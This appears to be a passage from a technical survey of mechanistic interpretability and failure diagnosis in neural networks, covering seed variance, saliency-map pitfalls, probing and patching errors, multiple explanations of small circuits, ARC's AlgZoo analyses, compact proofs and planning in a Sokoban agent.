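A failure that depends on chance can still be explainable. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes networks that were trained on addition and then tested on longer problems. At many network sizes, runs with different seeds fell into two clusters, one with good results and one with poor results. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) looks for the cause in language models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. An ability appeared abruptly when the model learned certain attention patterns that the task required. Chance affected whether and when a run learned these patterns, but a researcher can still look for the missing pattern in a model that fails.

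### Predicting the goal from the training

Brown and Young (2026) show in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that knowing how an agent was trained can help a lot in predicting what it will pursue, so the outcome is not entirely down to chance. They trained agents with 4.8 million parameters to reach an object, such as a red cross, in an 8-by-8 maze. Twelve agents learned a single goal, and 96 copies of these were then trained on a second goal. Another 190 agents were trained in different ways, including with a second object in the maze that earned no reward. The researchers tested all 298 agents on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

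Each agent's preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent. In about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

Shape usually influenced the agents' behavior more than color did. This differs from the yellow-gem result, but the red, blue and green goals here each appeared in only one color grid, while yellow appeared in two. Earlier training also affected later behavior. An agent that first learned to reach a blue diamond and then a cross still tended to go to blue objects and diamonds afterward.

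To predict preferences from the training alone, Brown and Young simulate how an agent comes to value each feature. A list φ records which features an object has, and ten numbers w change during training. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

where S is a table, fitted to the data, of how easily the agents learn each feature and how learning one affects the others. With only the goal in the maze, the simulated agent reaches it with probability eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ). Training on the goal raises its value to a fixed level, 1/τ, and if it runs until nothing changes, the new numbers are

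w′ = w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The first term in the brackets is the value the goal still lacks. If an agent already values one of the goal's features, less value is missing, so it learns less about the others. For example, suppose all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect each other, w starts at zero, and 1/τ is 2.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
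|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the last row, red already supplies half the value of the red cross. Training divides the remaining half between red and cross, so the agent assigns more value to red and less to crosses than if it had trained only on the red cross. Brown and Young saw the same pattern in their real agents.

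Across all 298 agents, the model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7 percent of clear cases, or 79.0 percent on a measure that considers only the relative preference between the two objects. A version given only the last training stage scored 77.3 and 71.7 percent. Leaving out only the order of the two stages barely reduced overall accuracy. The full model's accuracy suggests that most preferences were not accidents of individual runs.

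We can't tell from the study how large the accidental part is, because Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that the many related training histories serve a similar purpose to extra seeds. This is reasonable for averages such as the effect of shape, where one unusual agent hardly matters, but it leaves open whether a second agent with the same history would have had the same preferences. The model's errors could come from chance, or from causes that all runs share but the model leaves out.

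It is also a training-based explanation, because the ten numbers summarize behavior and nobody has looked for them in the networks. It might predict that an agent will prefer red objects without showing which computation makes the agent turn toward one.

### Is one network enough?

A developer could reply that these other networks don't matter. The company deploys one set of weights and needs to explain only that network's failures, so the explanation doesn't have to hold for the others.

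The reply is right about the mechanism, because researchers can locate a computation, predict its errors and repair it without training another network. He et al. certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in individual language models, with a guaranteed limit on the risk of error. But those claims were about which parts carry an answer, not why a model fails. Biderman et al. also accept that explaining one finished model's output is useful, for example for product assurance, but they consider it scientifically limited because it doesn't explain why the model developed the behavior.

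The developer has a problem when using the explanation to decide how to change training. Suppose an agent fails because it relies on the red grid, and half of all runs produce agents like it. The developer blames the training mazes, changes them, retrains once and finds that the failure is gone. A new seed alone would have removed it half the time. If the developer retrains five agents and none has the failure, luck is a less plausible explanation, because new seeds alone would produce that result only about 3 percent of the time. But if the failure appears in only 1 run in 512, five clean runs are almost no evidence that the change worked.

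The same confusion affects methods that trace a behavior to training examples. According to Biderman and colleagues, some of these methods estimate what would happen if someone reshuffled the data and trained again, while others estimate how each example affected one particular model. Both questions are legitimate, but researchers often mix them up. A developer needs the second kind of method to find where the deployed model's mistake came from and the first kind to help the next model avoid it.

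Training many networks and keeping the best one doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines image classifiers for which one can prove that small changes to an image won't change the answer. Some seeds gave much better guarantees than others. On handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one test set generally did well on a second. On another dataset, Mars Frost, the correlation between results on the two test sets was as low as 31 percent, so a developer who picked the best network on the first could easily have found that it did worse than expected on the second.

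## How can a convincing explanation be wrong?

A developer who needs to explain only one network can ignore how other training runs turned out. But the explanation can still be wrong, even if it fits every picture and measurement the developer has made.

### Stories about heat maps

A saliency map colors the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The gradient maps described earlier are one kind. Other methods blur or cover a small region and record how much the output changes.

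In Breakout, an Atari game, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Skilled agents often open a tunnel through the bricks, and the tunnel can light up on a saliency map. A person looking at the map might naturally conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested this conclusion by changing the game. They used a version of Breakout that lets a researcher set the position of every object, and they shifted or mirrored the bricks, tunnel included. If the agent had learned to recognize tunnels, the moved tunnel should have lit up about as much as the original. Instead, its brightness depended heavily on where things were on the screen. It became dimmer when they shifted the bricks to the left and brighter when they shifted them to the right. Mirroring the ball and paddle along with the bricks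 did not restore the original pattern.

This experiment measured the map, not the agent's play. The agent might still aim at tunnels, but only on one side of the screen. Testing this would require recording where it sends the ball. The experiment only shows that a bright tunnel in the map of one frame is poor evidence for a general skill.

The group's second game was Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the agent's own character, which suggested that the agent used the score to find its way. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward, often because it died early, so the score did affect its play. But the drop in reward varied from one change to another, while the brightness of the score hardly varied. Across the experiments, changes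 in brightness correlated only weakly with changes in reward, at 0.04 to 0.27.

In the same game, the group had the impression that enemies lit up more as they came closer. But over 1,000 frames, the measured correlations for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12. When the group deliberately moved the enemies, the correlations were close to zero.

Few researchers had run checks like these. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about an agent's behavior. Only three of the 46 claims in those papers came with further experiments. One paper claimed that an agent shot at a diver because it had "misunderstood" the diver as an enemy. It is hard to see what result would count against that claim. The group recommends stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them and what behavior should follow,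 so that researchers can change the game and see whether the claim is wrong.

A researcher who changes the game can easily change more than intended. For example, moving an enemy closer also changes which escape routes are open. If the agent then behaves differently, the cause could be the enemy's distance or the change in escape routes.

### Does the map depend on the network?

More basically, a saliency map may look sensible without reflecting anything about the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They made a map for a trained image classifier, replaced the weights of its top layer with random numbers and made the map again. They then did the same with each layer below, one at a time, until no learned weights were left. If the map stays the same throughout, it can't explain what the network learned.

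Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map every time. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using a trained network. Plain gradient maps changed substantially, as they should.

The result for integrated gradients, the method behind the CoinRun display, was mixed. The bird in the photograph was still recognizable after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers changed. The bird may have stayed recognizable because the method multiplies each gradient by the input. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero whatever the weights are, so a bright object on a dark background keeps its outline. The signs therefore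 carry more of the information about the network than the outline, which comes from the image. The CoinRun display kept the signs and applied the method to a hidden layer, whose activations depend on learned weights, so this result doesn't directly carry over to it.

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95 percent of the labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its label, although the digit's shape no longer had any connection to the label.

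A method can pass the randomized-weights test and still be useless. As Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, random noise passes it with excellent marks. A common measure of how similar two maps are contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps in a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the test registers a large change.

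An accurate map can also do badly on a test that randomizes the network's upper layers. Suppose the lower layers don't respond to the lake in a photograph. The upper layers then can't respond to it either, whatever their weights, so an accurate map leaves the lake blank both before and after those weights are randomized. Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation did better than plain or integrated gradients on a different test, in which they blurred parts of the image and compared the effect on the output with the map.

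The choice of task also affects whether a method passes the sanity check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed. So a failure is a reason to suspect a method, but it can have other causes, and a pass doesn't mean that the method's maps are right.

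### The right objects for the wrong reason

Even a map that correctly marks what a network uses can hide a mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from earlier work on Pong, a game in which two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The maps of trained agents highlighted the ball and both paddles. A person would watch the same objects, so the agents appeared to play sensibly.

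But the game moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. That paddle's height is therefore a good guide to the ball's height, and the agents had learned to rely on it. When researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved, the agents played worse.

The map was accurate, since the agents did use the opponent's paddle. But a map has only one number for each position, so it can't show how the network uses the information there. One agent could use the ball's horizontal position to time its move and the opponent's paddle to choose the height. Another could follow the ball directly and use the opponent's paddle only to plan its next shot. Both could produce a map with all three objects highlighted.

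Delfosse and colleagues built a version of Pong that separates these possibilities better than the map does. They overwrite the game's memory so that the opponent stands still whenever the ball is traveling toward the agent. The opponent has already hit the ball by then and can't affect its path, so an agent that follows the ball should play as well as before.

This is one of more than 200 variations that the group made of Atari games, most of them meant to be no harder than the original. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a highway, and one variation stops all the cars. About 130 people each practiced one of 15 games, then played both the original and a variation. They did much better on 11 of the variations than on the originals, and noticeably better on two. They did slightly worse on one and clearly worse on another, which had a new Ms. Pac-Man maze. IMPALA, the type of pixel-based agent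 that coped best, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

The comparison with people makes it unlikely that the agents fail just because the variations are harder. It doesn't show that each agent had learned a shortcut, because an agent can also fail when the screen looks unfamiliar. The case for a shortcut is stronger in Pong, where the change affects one cue, but an opponent that stands still is also new to the agent. A closer test would check where the agent's paddle is when it misses. If the agent uses the opponent's paddle to judge height, it should move toward the height at which that paddle stopped. If it fails only because the screen is unfamiliar, its misses should show no such pattern.

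### Information the network doesn't use

Probes raise a similar problem inside the network. As with the Craftax agent, a probe can be accurate without revealing what the network uses.

A probe's accuracy may also come mostly from what the probe itself learns, rather than from the network. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe a check for this called a control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. The researcher assigns random labels to the inputs, trains the same kind of probe on those labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. Suppose a probe for "enemy ahead" is right 92 percent of the time, but the same kind of probe learns random labels with 88 percent accuracy. The difference is only 4 points, so the 92 percent may be due more to the probe's ability to memorize than to the network.

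Very flexible probes are especially risky. Barez and colleagues cite Sutter and colleagues (2025), who showed that a complex enough mapping can match even a network with random weights to an algorithm the researcher chooses. The survey by Barez and colleagues therefore recommends using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random representations.

A control task still can't show whether the network uses the information. Researchers try to test this with amnesic probing, in which they erase the direction the probe learned and check whether the network's behavior changes. Hilton and colleagues also erased a direction to make their agent blind to saws, but they chose the direction by attribution.

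Erasure can wrongly suggest that a network uses a feature, or that it doesn't. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on ordinary CoinRun levels to detect whether a coin is in view. Since the coin always stands near the end wall, the probe may have learned to detect the wall instead. Erasing the probe's direction would then remove information about the wall from the later layers, and the critic's estimate would drop. The researcher would conclude that the critic uses the coin. Testing the probe on frames with a coin and no wall would expose the error, but the researcher would have to suspect the wall to think of that test.

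If erasing information from a network doesn't change its behavior, the network may still use that information, because it may have a second copy elsewhere. The erasure may also have been incomplete, or it may have damaged something else the network needs.

### A patch that opens an unused route

Activation patching can mislead, although it seems safer because it changes the network and measures the result. The change can put the network into a state it never reaches on its own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole layer or channel.

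Let a and b be the activations of the same component in two runs, and let v be a direction of length 1. To patch the direction from run A into run B, the researcher computes

b′ = b + (v·a − v·b) v

Suppose a component has only two activations. The first is 1 in run A and −1 in run B, but the later layers don't use it. Their response to the component equals the second activation, which is 0 in both runs, so the component contributes nothing to the difference between the runs.

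| What is copied from run A into run B | Activations in run B | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction, v = (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the diagonal patch has an effect. The first number differs between the runs, and the patch converts part of that difference into a change in the second number, the one the later layers use. The patch produces the state (0, 1), which occurs in neither run, but a researcher who saw only the last row would think the diagonal direction carries the information that distinguishes the two runs.

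Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in a language model that completes the sentence about Mary and John. They used a search method that adjusts a direction until patching it has the desired effect on the output. The search found a direction that seemed to record the positions of the names, but it was in a layer that earlier work had found contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that passed further tests of its role. So they don't reject the technique, but they want more evidence than the effect of the patch.

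Small agents have more than enough dimensions for this mistake to occur. The last layer of the CoinRun network turns 512 activations into ten outputs, so at least 502 independent directions in those activations have no effect on any output. A search for an influential direction could mix one of these with a direction along which the activations normally stay constant.

In the table, copying the whole component has no effect, and neither does copying either number alone. This suggests a check. In a real network, one can split the direction into the part that the next layer uses and the part it doesn't, and patch each part alone. If neither patch has an effect, the result of patching both together is suspect.

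Such a result could also mean that the component contains two real signals that normally cancel each other, and that the patch separated them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because their results suggest that a direction of this kind exists in nearly every layer of a certain type that lies between two communicating parts of the model. It would be odd for all those layers to contain signals that cancel perfectly. This argument relies on plausibility, so someone could dispute it in a particular case.

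*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 reply by Wu and colleagues, which argues in part that explanations found in this way are still useful because they let researchers predict and control the model's behavior. That is a reasonable answer if the aim is control, but it is less helpful for diagnosing a failure. A route that is inactive on the inputs where the agent fails can't be the cause of those failures, even if a patch through it would stop them.

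### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

Even if an explanation avoids all these errors and passes a strict causal test, a different explanation may pass the same test. Méloux and colleagues studied this in networks small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, with 18 connections in total. They trained it to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is true. Then they tried to explain it with each of the two strategies that researchers use on larger networks.

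The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues deleted different sets of units and connections and tested whether what remained could still compute XOR. They found 85 circuits that made no mistakes. For each circuit, they looked for ways to label its units as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

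It is easy to see how one unit can have more than one label. Suppose a unit adds up the two inputs.

| Inputs | Activation | True if above 0.5 | True if above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | False | False |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | True | False |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | True | True |

With the lower threshold, the unit computes "or". With the higher one, it computes "and". Both labels agree with every activation.

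The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for places in the network that behave like its intermediate steps. Researchers test a match by changing a step in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network and comparing the outputs. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR on the same network and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second, excluding networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2 percent did under the second. Networks trained to compute more logic gates at once had fewer explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because they had fewer units to spare for each gate.

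The group also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, but those alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Two circuits that differ by one useless connection count as two. The unit in the table counts how many inputs are true, and both labels follow from that description, but the method allowed only labels with two values. Deleting everything outside a circuit shows that the circuit could do the job alone, not that the full network relies on it. Still, two different algorithms passed a causal test with perfect scores, so a perfect score can't establish that a network uses the proposed algorithm.

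Choosing the smallest explanation doesn't solve the problem. In these experiments, that rule still left more than one candidate, and Méloux and colleagues ask why an entirely different explanation should be rejected just because it needs one more unit. They suggest stricter tests, which would also require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

We can also rule out some explanations of a failure by testing the agent where they predict different behavior. For the maze agent, such tests can't separate two explanations that predict the same move in every maze. That may not matter to someone who only wants to know when the agent will fail, but it matters to someone who wants to repair it, because the two explanations may attribute the failure to different weights.

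### Scoring an explanation of a failure

Barez and colleagues hope to catch errors like these by judging every explanation on five dimensions together, each with suggested measurements. They say researchers often report selected examples, leave out simple baselines and reward explanations for being understandable rather than faithful. The framework wasn't designed specifically for failures, and the scores depend a lot on which behavior one puts into the formulas.

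Specificity is a good example. To compute it, one takes the size of an edit's effect on the target behavior and divides it by the sum of the sizes of its effects on all the behaviors tested, including the target. Hilton and colleagues' saw edit raised deaths on saws by 12.39 percentage points and changed the other three kinds of failure by 0, 0.04 and 0.03 points. Its specificity is therefore

12.39 / (12.39 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.03) ≈ 0.99

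This is almost perfect, and it is good evidence that the direction helps the agent avoid saws. But it doesn't explain why the original agent sometimes died on saws. To explain those deaths, we would need an edit that prevents them, and we would have to use the original failure as the target behavior in the formula.

The necessity score is similarly ambiguous. Setting channel 121 to zero in the maze agent fixed some failures and caused others. On the mazes where the unedited agent had failed, failures fell by 27 percent, which gives a necessity score of 0.27. Across all the test mazes, the failure rate fell from 57.9 to 45.7 percent, which gives a score of 0.21. The first score excludes new failures on mazes that the agent used to solve, so researchers should report both.

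For patching, the survey describes a recovery score, which is the change the patch causes divided by the total difference between the two runs. This score can be very misleading when an agent's failure is partly bad luck. Suppose the agent jumps with a probability of 0.50 on a frame where it died and 0.52 on a similar frame where it survived. If a patch raises the first probability to 0.56, the recovery score is 0.06 / 0.02 = 3, or 300 percent. The survey notes this weakness and mentions a newer version that stays between 0 and 1.

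For a rare failure, one should use only the failing inputs to measure how well attributions match real interventions and how complete the explanation is. Those inputs would barely affect an average over all levels.

A stable explanation should hold under more than a change of random seed. For language models, the survey also suggests rewording the prompt. For a game agent, one could change the background or the color of the walls. If an explanation of the Pong agent's misses holds on only one background, it probably describes something about that background.

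The survey also recommends comparing the identified parts with randomly chosen parts of the same size. This would rule out some explanations that merely sound good. It wouldn't rule out the kind of direction that Makelov and colleagues warn about, because the search selects that direction for its effect, which would easily exceed the effect of a random direction.

The measurement closest to diagnosis is how much an explanation raises people's chances of fixing an error. An explanation can be true and still score close to zero if, as with the coin agent, people can make the repair without it. A false one can score well if it happens to send people to the right part of the network. Barez and colleagues therefore advise against relying on any single dimension, though they admit that measuring all five takes a lot of resources and that nobody has a principled way to decide what score is high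 enough.

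## Does understanding how a tiny network works explain its errors?

Suppose a network makes 50 mistakes on 10,000 inputs, about the rate at which the CoinRun agent failed its levels. A researcher writes a description of how the network works that gives the same output as the network on 9,800 of those inputs. The 200 inputs where the two differ could include all 50 mistakes. The description would then not help explain why the network fails, even though most people would call it a good explanation.

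A description can even score better if it leaves out the network's mistakes. An algorithm that always gives the right answer agrees with this network on 9,950 inputs and differs only on the 50 that the network gets wrong.

| Description | Outputs it reproduces | Mistakes it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Rough, misses every mistake | 9,800 | 0 of 50 |
| Algorithm that is always right | 9,950 | 0 of 50 |
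| Rough, captures most mistakes | 9,800 | 40 of 50 |

Only the description in the last row would help with a diagnosis, yet overall agreement ranks it below the algorithm that is never wrong.

Nobody can write down what millions of weights do without simplifying, so a large network's size could account for the missing 2 percent. That explanation doesn't work for a network with a few dozen or a few hundred weights.

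### Finding the second-largest number

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, each trained on a simple task with a known right answer. The ones ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers, one at a time, and output the position of the second-largest. For the list 3, 7, 5, the answer is the third position.

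A network with d hidden units reads a list of n numbers as follows:

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ), scores = W_oh hₙ

xₜ is the number the network reads at step t, and h is the list of hidden activations, which starts at zero. The three W's are tables of weights, with d + d² + nd weights in all. The network's answer is the position with the highest score.

| Hidden units | Numbers in the list | Weights | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
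|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less understood |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Not understood |

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. ARC built a network by hand that always finds it, using only the weights +1 and −1. If the inputs are 3 and then 5, the hidden activations are first (3, 0) and then (2, 0). The scores are 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network outputs the first position, which holds the 3. For any two numbers x₀ and x₁, the scores are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, so the larger number's position never scores higher.

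The trained network comes close to this. ARC divided all possible pairs of numbers into six regions and showed that, in each one, the second position's score minus the first's is

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

with positive a₀ and a₁ that depend on the region. In four regions, the sign of Δ is always right. The other two contain the pairs of nearly equal numbers. There a₀ and a₁ ought to be equal, but they differ by about 1 part in 2,048. If a₁ is slightly too big, for example, the network gets the pair 1.0002 and 1.0000 wrong, because the imbalance outweighs the difference between the numbers.

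On a graph of x₀ against x₁, the pairs that go wrong form two thin wedges along the diagonal, each about 1/4,096 of a radian wide. The test numbers come from a normal distribution, which makes every direction on the graph equally likely, so the error rate is the share of a full circle that the wedges take up:

2 × (1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the error rate ARC measured. The explanation also passes the five tests for a mechanistic explanation. It locates the fault, predicts which untried pairs the network will get wrong, and shows what to change. Because it follows from the weights by proof, it excludes any rival explanation that predicts different answers. It also accounts for the pairs the network gets right. So for at least one trained network, understanding how it works does explain its errors.

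### Grading an explanation by its estimate

For ARC, explaining why a network performs well means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. ARC grades the estimate in two ways.

One way to test an explanation of a network's accuracy is to compare it with sampling. Running the network on N random lists gives an estimate of its accuracy p, with an average squared error of p(1 − p)/N. For the 432-weight network, the typical error is about 2 percentage points with 100 lists and about 0.2 points with 10,000. The explanation should give an estimate as close as sampling does with the same amount of computation. For the 10-weight network, the explanation took a handful of operations to match an estimate from tens of thousands of samples.

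The other method, which ARC calls surprise accounting, counts in bits the unexplained coincidences an explanation relies on. The 10-weight explanation needs 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of the weights and 4 bits for comparisons in the four safe regions. Two near-equalities, each holding to within 1 part in 2,048, add 11 bits each, for a total of 40. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network, and thinks this one plausibly meets that standard.

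Surprise accounting prevents a researcher from presenting a long list of cases as an explanation. ARC concedes that its own analysis of the 10-weight network was close to such a list. In deeper networks the number of regions grows exponentially, and listing them would soon take more bits than the weights.

Comparing an explanation's estimate of accuracy with one from sampling also penalizes explanations that ignore the network's mistakes. Describing the 432-weight network as an algorithm that is always right implies an accuracy of 100 percent. That is 4.7 points too high, a larger error than that of a typical estimate from 100 random lists. The comparison is weak for our purposes because an explanation could estimate the average accuracy correctly without identifying which lists the network gets wrong. The explanation of the 10-weight network happened to estimate the average correctly and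 identify those lists.

For the 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region, and its method was about as efficient as sampling. The analysis also led to a hand-built version of the network that is 99.99 percent accurate.

### Where 432 weights become too many

The 432-weight network is too deep for this approach, so ARC looked for hidden units with a recognizable job. Two of them, neurons 2 and 4, form a nearly separate circuit that keeps track of the largest number so far. On the list 3, 7, 5 it works like this:

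| Number read | Neuron 2 (largest earlier number) | Neuron 4 (how far the new number exceeds it) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 |

The two activations always add up to the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Other neurons build on this pair. Neuron 6 approximately computes the largest number, leaving out the second-to-last one, and subtracts the most recent number. Neuron 1 does the same with the third-to-last number left out.

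ARC applied this idea fully in a hand-built network that computes all ten of these "leave-one-out" maximums. The network needs 22 hidden units instead of 16 and is 99 percent accurate.

That is a good way to solve the task, but it can't explain most of the trained network's errors. The handmade network is wrong on about 1 percent of lists and the trained one on 4.7 percent. Even if the trained network made all of the handmade network's mistakes, about 79 percent of its errors would still be unexplained. ARC also could not match most of the trained network's hidden units to units in the handmade one. Five of the 16 hidden units have few strong connections, which is why people can interpret them, but most of the other 11 are densely connected. ARC's descriptions are also approximate, and their errors matter more as the neurons get more complicated.

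ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does, and says it would regard success as a major breakthrough. Volunteers have since described more of the network. One reported that it reaches 100 percent accuracy if every input number except the two largest is set to zero, so the smaller numbers seem to cause its errors. That is a useful clue, but it comes from changing the inputs, and nobody seems to have produced the estimate ARC asked for.

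### An algorithm that is never wrong

Researchers have had more success with modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 7 = 4. In a history of the field, Barez and colleagues list Nanda and colleagues' 2023 work on modular arithmetic among the early studies of toy models. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) describes an earlier analysis that found an algorithm based on waves of different frequencies in a one-layer transformer. It also reports similar structure in recurrent networks, where changing the weights confirmed that the frequencies matter for accuracy.

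In an idealized form, the algorithm treats each number as an angle and gives every possible answer c the score

S(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where a and b are the numbers to add, p is the size of the clock and k runs over a few frequencies. The cosine of zero is 1, its highest value, so the correct answer always gets the top score.

With only the frequency k = 1 on a 12-hour clock, the correct answer 4 scores 1 and its neighbor 5 scores 0.87, so a small disturbance could make 5 score higher than 4. If the network also uses k = 5, 4 scores 2 and the best wrong answers score 1.

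*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) found the same circular arrangement of numbers in transformers whose inner layers kept their random initial weights. Training changed only the weights that turn symbols into activations and activations into answers, yet these networks also did modular addition perfectly. A circle in the embeddings is therefore weak evidence about what training did to the layers in between.

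The wave algorithm is an excellent explanation of why a network gets the right answer, and if the network is always right there is no failure to explain. For a network that sometimes slipped, it would be the middle row of the opening table. We could write the network's real scores as

S(c) + r(c)

where r is whatever the algorithm leaves out. If S puts the right answer ahead by 1 and r is never larger than 0.4 in either direction, the network can't make a mistake. If r can reach 0.6, it might lift a wrong answer above the right one. So the errors depend on r, which is the part researchers discard when they describe the algorithm.

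### What a proof does with the remainder

Researchers can keep the remainder and put a limit on it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) for one-layer transformers that find the largest of several numbers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. Researchers turn their explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy from its weights. The program should finish quickly, and the guarantee should be as close as possible to the network's real accuracy.

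Without an explanation, a program can still find exactly how often the network is wrong by running it on every input. For lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each, there are about 16.8 million inputs. An explanation lets the program check many lists at once. If it has verified that the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output, it only has to check that nothing else in the network can change the answer.

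Gross and colleagues found that understanding the network better gave more efficient proofs. They could also grade an explanation by how tight a guarantee it allowed, because a more faithful explanation allows a tighter one.

Even incomplete proofs of this kind could help find rare errors. Suppose a proof establishes that the network is correct on 9,000 specific inputs out of 10,000. If the network makes 50 mistakes, all of them must be among the other 1,000. Someone searching those would find a mistake in one of every 20 inputs on average, rather than one in 200 across all 10,000.

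The main obstacle Gross and colleagues report is "compounding structureless errors", small leftover errors with no known pattern. A worst-case proof has to assume that all of them count against the right answer. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points and there are 16 leftover errors, each adding or subtracting half a point. Together they could subtract 8 points, so the proof can't guarantee that the network gets this input right. But if their signs are random, the total is typically only about 2 points, and the network usually gets the answer right.

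But on about one input in 480, at least 14 of the 16 leftovers happen to point the wrong way, and the network makes a mistake. No single weight or unit causes these mistakes, and removing any one leftover wouldn't prevent any of them. The numbers are made up, but the example shows how a network could make rare errors with no better explanation than an unlucky sum, even if we understood its main algorithm perfectly.

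Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens instead of worst-case guarantees. That would help with average accuracy, but it is less clearly an improvement for rare errors. A method that treats the unexplained parts of the network's computation as random could estimate how often they add up to an error without predicting when. They also note that their transformers were very simple, that they could not shorten one part of the proof by much, and that the proofs didn't lead to any qualitatively new insights.

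### A network that plans its moves

Most of these networks do a calculation and stop, but Sokoban requires a long series of decisions. The player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one stands on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the level impossible to solve.

Several groups have studied networks of one design that play Sokoban well. The version in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) has 1.29 million parameters, around 3,000 times as many as ARC's unexplained network. It has three convolutional layers with memory and runs all three layers three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 channels, each with one activation per square of the board. The network learned only from rewards, with no built-in model of how the game works.

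In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off each square. A second set of probes predicted how the agent would next step onto each square. Together, the predictions looked like routes from boxes to targets, and they improved when the agent had extra time before its first move.

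To test whether the agent follows these plans, the group built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They used the probes' directions to edit the activations to represent the long route. When they edited the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 percent of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 percent. Edits of a similar size in random directions succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 percent of attempts, respectively.

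Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the probes weren't necessary, because many single channels already stand for a direction of movement. If a "right" channel is active at a square, the network plans to push a box right from that square. Some of these channels hold moves for the next few steps and others hold moves for much later, so the network can plan for two boxes to pass through the same square in different directions at different times.

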